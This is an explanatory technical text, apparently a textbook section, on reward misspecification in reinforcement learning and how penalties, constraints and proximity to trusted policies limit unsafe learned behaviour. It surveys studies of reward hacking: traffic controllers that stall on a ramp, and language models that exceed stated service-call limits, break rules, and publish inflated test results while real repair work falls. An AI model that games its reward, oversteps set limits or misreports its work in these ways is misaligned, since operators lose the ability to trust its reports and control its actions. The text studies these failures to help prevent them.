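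Monitoring after approval can expose faults before they cause a collision. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they advise a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these reports. The TCAS reports showed which normal procedures caused unnecessary alerts, and the developers of ACAS X used those reports to decide what to tune.

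## When the policy is learned and the optimum is not reached

The penalty theorems describe optimal policies. Training by trial and error may stop before it reaches one, so the learned policy can be unsafe even if the reward's optimal policy is safe. A learned policy can also look safe under a bad reward because training has not yet found the unsafe behaviour that earns more.

The two-setting plant can show both cases. Suppose a learner controls only the probability that the plant pushes at each step, and the discount factor is 0.95. A penalty of 50 is below the threshold of 81, and a penalty of 200 is well above it.

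| Share of steps spent pushing | Chance of failing within 100 steps | Return with a penalty of 50 | Return with a penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| 50% | 39% | 22.8 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 63% | 25.2 | 0 |

A half-trained policy that pushes half the time has a 39% chance of failure under either penalty. Further training makes the plant safer with a penalty of 200, because pushing less raises the return, but more dangerous with a penalty of 50. Under the smaller penalty, a learner that so far pushes only 5% of the time still meets the operators' 5% limit, but the next improvement in its return will take it over that limit.

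Near-ties just above the threshold matter more for a learner than for an exact solver, because a learner usually stops further from the optimum. A larger penalty limits how often a near-optimal policy can fail. Among policies that push at a fixed rate, one within 5% of the best return has at most about a 4% chance of failure with a penalty of 200, and 0.5% with a penalty of 1,000. The designer has to weigh this benefit against the slower learning that Nangue Tasse and colleagues observed with larger penalties.

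### Separating search errors from reward errors

A reviewer can start by recording the operational measures and the return under the training reward at regular points in training. If the return rises while the failure rate falls, the search is probably unfinished. If both rise, the reward favours unsafe behaviour, and more training will make the policy less safe.

When the curves are flat or noisy, it helps to have a policy that is known to be safe, such as the operators' existing one. The reviewer computes its return under the training reward. If the unsafe trained policy has a higher return, the reviewer can conclude that the reward is wrong without knowing the optimum. If the safe policy has a higher return, training has missed a better policy. This happened to Miller and colleagues, whose network learned a safe policy only after they doubled the size of its layers. The reward could still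 be wrong in this case, because another unsafe policy may have an even higher return.

Careful running of the plant has a return of 20. With a penalty of 50, the unsafe policy that pushes half the time earns more than that, 22.8, so the reward is wrong. With a penalty of 200, the same policy earns only 9.1, so the search has not yet found the best policy.

A designer who has a trustworthy reward that is too resource-intensive for routine use can also train the same model twice. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) did this with three language models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, training one copy of each on the true reward and another on a deliberately wrong one. In one task, the instructions set a word limit and the wrong reward was higher for outputs that exceeded it. Averaged over three tasks, the copies trained on the wrong reward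 exploited it in 87% of their outputs, while the copies trained on the true reward showed the same behaviour in 5%.

All of that 5% came from a programming task, where the wrong reward function rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. Between 11% and 15% of the programs from the correctly rewarded models also passed only some tests. The true reward for such programs was zero, so they show how far the models still were from the optimum. The 87% doesn't indicate how often ordinary rewards go wrong, since Yan and Hewitt built these rewards to contradict the task.

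### Jumps as the policy network grows

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how the effects of a wrong reward change as the learner improves. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, trained neural networks of many sizes on them, and scored the resulting policies with a separate true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

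| Simulation | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell in a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari river game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a few self-driving cars join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, and the flawed one replaces journey time with average speed. Cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, the controlled car stopped on the ramp and stayed there. The more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never arrived.

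In the pandemic task, the controller sets the severity of social distancing rules, and the flawed reward ignores their political downsides. Larger networks kept both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low by imposing strict rules earlier, but at that point the public could see little sign of infection.

Whether the glucose result is a failure depends on whose criterion we use. The flawed reward measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, with insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient who has to choose the cheapest plan, though many doctors would call it a success.

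The jumps matter most to a reviewer because steady improvement across tests on small networks may not predict how the next larger network will behave. Other improvements in the learner had similar effects. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although Pan and colleagues do not list that game among their five failures. The operational checks therefore need repeating whenever the network, the sensors, the actuators or the length of training changes.

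Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time in a traffic task but only 45% of the time in the pandemic task. Guessing would achieve 50%, and each of the detectors they report in detail scored below 60% on at least one task. Comparing actions is a poor substitute for measuring journey times or hospital admissions.

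All of this evidence comes from simulators and networks trained from scratch. It shows that jumps can happen but gives little indication of how common they are in large models.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A flawed reward can agree well with the true one until a learner starts to optimize it. In most of the tasks where Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall, the two rewards still had a strong positive correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a hackable proxy on this observation. The proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and the proxy's optimal policy must have a lower true return than the base policy. A trained policy that has not reached the optimum can also be hacking the proxy, if its true return is lower than the base policy's.

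They tested it on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, and also on a language model and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the glucose simulation they reversed the roles, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy but kept close to the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
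|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five tasks. In the tomato grid, training on the true reward also clearly failed to find the optimum, reaching 8.54 although a policy with a true return of 9.17 exists.

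To keep a policy close to the base, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a charge that depends on how differently the two policies spend their time. If $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted visits that policy $\pi$ makes to each state and action, and $\mu_b(s,a)$ is the base policy's share, the difference is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)} - 1$$

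Suppose the two-setting plant restarts at once after a failure, and its operators push in one step out of ten. A policy that pushes in two steps out of ten has a divergence of 0.11, and one that always pushes has a divergence of 9. If the operators never push, any policy that pushes has an infinite divergence.

The charge comes from a theorem. Let $P$ be the policy's improvement over the base in average proxy reward per step, and $T$ its improvement in average true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

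$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that improves the proxy by one standard deviation must also improve the true reward if its divergence is below 2.8. At a divergence of 4, the same policy could make the true reward 0.25 standard deviations worse.

Ordinary training of language models also keeps the new policy near the old one, but it measures closeness by comparing the probabilities of individual actions. Over many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the glucose task, slightly smaller doses of insulin eventually took patients far outside the healthy range. Even at its best setting, the standard penalty on action probabilities left the glucose and pandemic policies about the same as the base policies. The two methods are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single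 reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that act over many steps.

This approach has a serious gap for safety because the correlation depends only on what happens under the base policy, and a good base policy rarely fails. Suppose operators run a plant at outputs of 1 and 2 equally often, and a failure with a true penalty of 200 happens once in a million steps at either output. A proxy that counts output but includes no penalty for failure still has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward.

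The correlation is also hard to know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the earlier method chose its setting by looking at the true reward, which a designer does not have. They train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound:

$$T \ge r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

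In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations at a divergence of 2, compared with 0.19 before. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the new one does not show that any additional policies are better than the base.

On the same five tasks, Liu and colleagues' policies had higher worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, as they were trained to. Liu and colleagues still had to assume a correlation. After trying several values, they chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose. A safety reviewer would want to examine runs that enter states the base policy never visits, but the worst-case scores exclude those runs. Liu and colleagues do report separately how much time each policy spends in such states.

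### A separate cost for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice as plant engineers, between a single reward that includes safety and a separate safety cost with a limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. When people make a single comparison for each pair, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the weighting they use is only implicit in the reward model.

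Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments, then maximized expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. After three rounds, human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, more helpful and less harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports similar gains for the same model, but measures them with learned reward and cost models. As with the utility tests for the hydroelectric dam, this evaluation would not reveal a fault in those models.

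Safe RLHF limits the average cost of responses, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a response safe only if its own cost is zero or less. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −0.4, which meets an average limit of zero even though one of the ten is unsafe.

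*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a different objection, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Its method replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of a constraint.

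Each of these methods controls a learned cost, which is itself only a proxy for harm. If the cost model misses a kind of harmful response, the language model can meet the limit and still produce it. Laidlaw and colleagues make this criticism of constrained learning in general, saying that it moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. The reward model can be wrong as well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture

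$$\text{reward} = \alpha \times \text{true acceptability} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{spurious score}$$

where the spurious score might reflect, say, the length of a response. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a response that is 0.1 less acceptable still ranks higher if its spurious score is more than 0.4 higher.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

Adding a correct constraint does not fix a wrong reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that a system can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. For example, the dam's controller could obey a hard limit on the water level and still leave the turbine off, because the reward ignores electricity.

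Singha proposes to trust the reward less where there is disagreement about it. The method replaces the estimated value $\mu$ of each action with

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the spread among several estimates of the value, $\sigma_h$ is the spread among human ratings of the reward, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each counts. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates or the ratings differ. That assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. For example, if three engineers all forget about electricity, their ratings will agree but still be wrong.

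The formula also raises the scores of uncertain actions when their values are negative. Suppose one action has a known value of −60 and another has an estimated value of −100, with enough disagreement to make the denominator 2. The adjusted values are −60 and −50, so the controller picks the worse and less certain action. Singha proves that the filter lowers the scores of uncertain actions only when their values are positive, so it is a poor match for a reward with large failure penalties.

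The main result comes from a toy task with simulated human ratings. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid can reach a goal worth 10 or collect smaller rewards from traps that the designer wants it to avoid. In the last 100 runs of training, an ordinary learner visited traps about 4,290 times and the new method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Some fall was inevitable, because the ordinary learner collected so much of its reward from traps, but 1.2 is so far below 10 that the robot probably seldom reached the goal. If so, the method avoids traps by giving up the task, which is the same fault as that of the car that never moves.

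### When breaking a stated limit pays

A reward can also measure the work accurately but omit a limit on how to do it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks of this kind. In one, the model has to complete computing jobs and may call an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the service accepts more. Before each task is used, checks confirm that the model can finish it within the limit and that some violation earns more reward than any permitted solution could.

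Shen compared training on the task reward alone with training on the task reward minus a penalty of 1 for any run that broke a limit. In theory, the penalty is large enough if it exceeds the best return with a violation minus the best return without one. Each figure below comes from 48 runs of the task with the outside service. Work has a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
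|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs completed within the limits | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done under a tight limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Average work done under a looser limit | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Someone who looked only at the work would have seen the task reward produce steady progress. The last row suggests that the penalty did not just make the model overly cautious, since the model used the extra calls when the instructions allowed them.

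In another task, the model had to repair software and publish test results, and the reward depended on the published results. Training on this reward pushed the reported score close to its maximum while the real repair work fell from 0.93 to 0.21 in the version with looser permissions. In the restricted version, all 48 runs broke the rules after training, compared with one before. An independent measure of the work would have revealed this fault, but it would not have revealed the excess service calls, because the work in that case was real.

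The results also show that a model can look fairly safe until training improves. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, 18.8% of the runs under a tight limit gained from a violation early in training. After 128 training updates, 97.9% did.

Adding the penalty late was much less effective than starting with it. Shen further trained a model that had already learned to break limits. It broke them in 44 of 48 runs without the penalty and in 34 with it. The reported task rewards do not exceed 1, so a penalty of 1 was probably above the theoretical threshold. If so, the reward was sound, and most of the remaining violations were search errors left over from the model's earlier training, which would not have affected an exact solver.

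Some of the safer behaviour carried over to unfamiliar tasks. In a set of release tasks where the rules on evidence and approval changed partway through, the model trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of its runs without a violation, compared with 53.1% after training on the task reward alone and 67.2% before any training. When those tasks also included changing permissions for an outside service, the gap between the two trained models narrowed, with 56% for the penalty and 45% for the task reward. Shen did not test whether larger models learn violations faster or slower.
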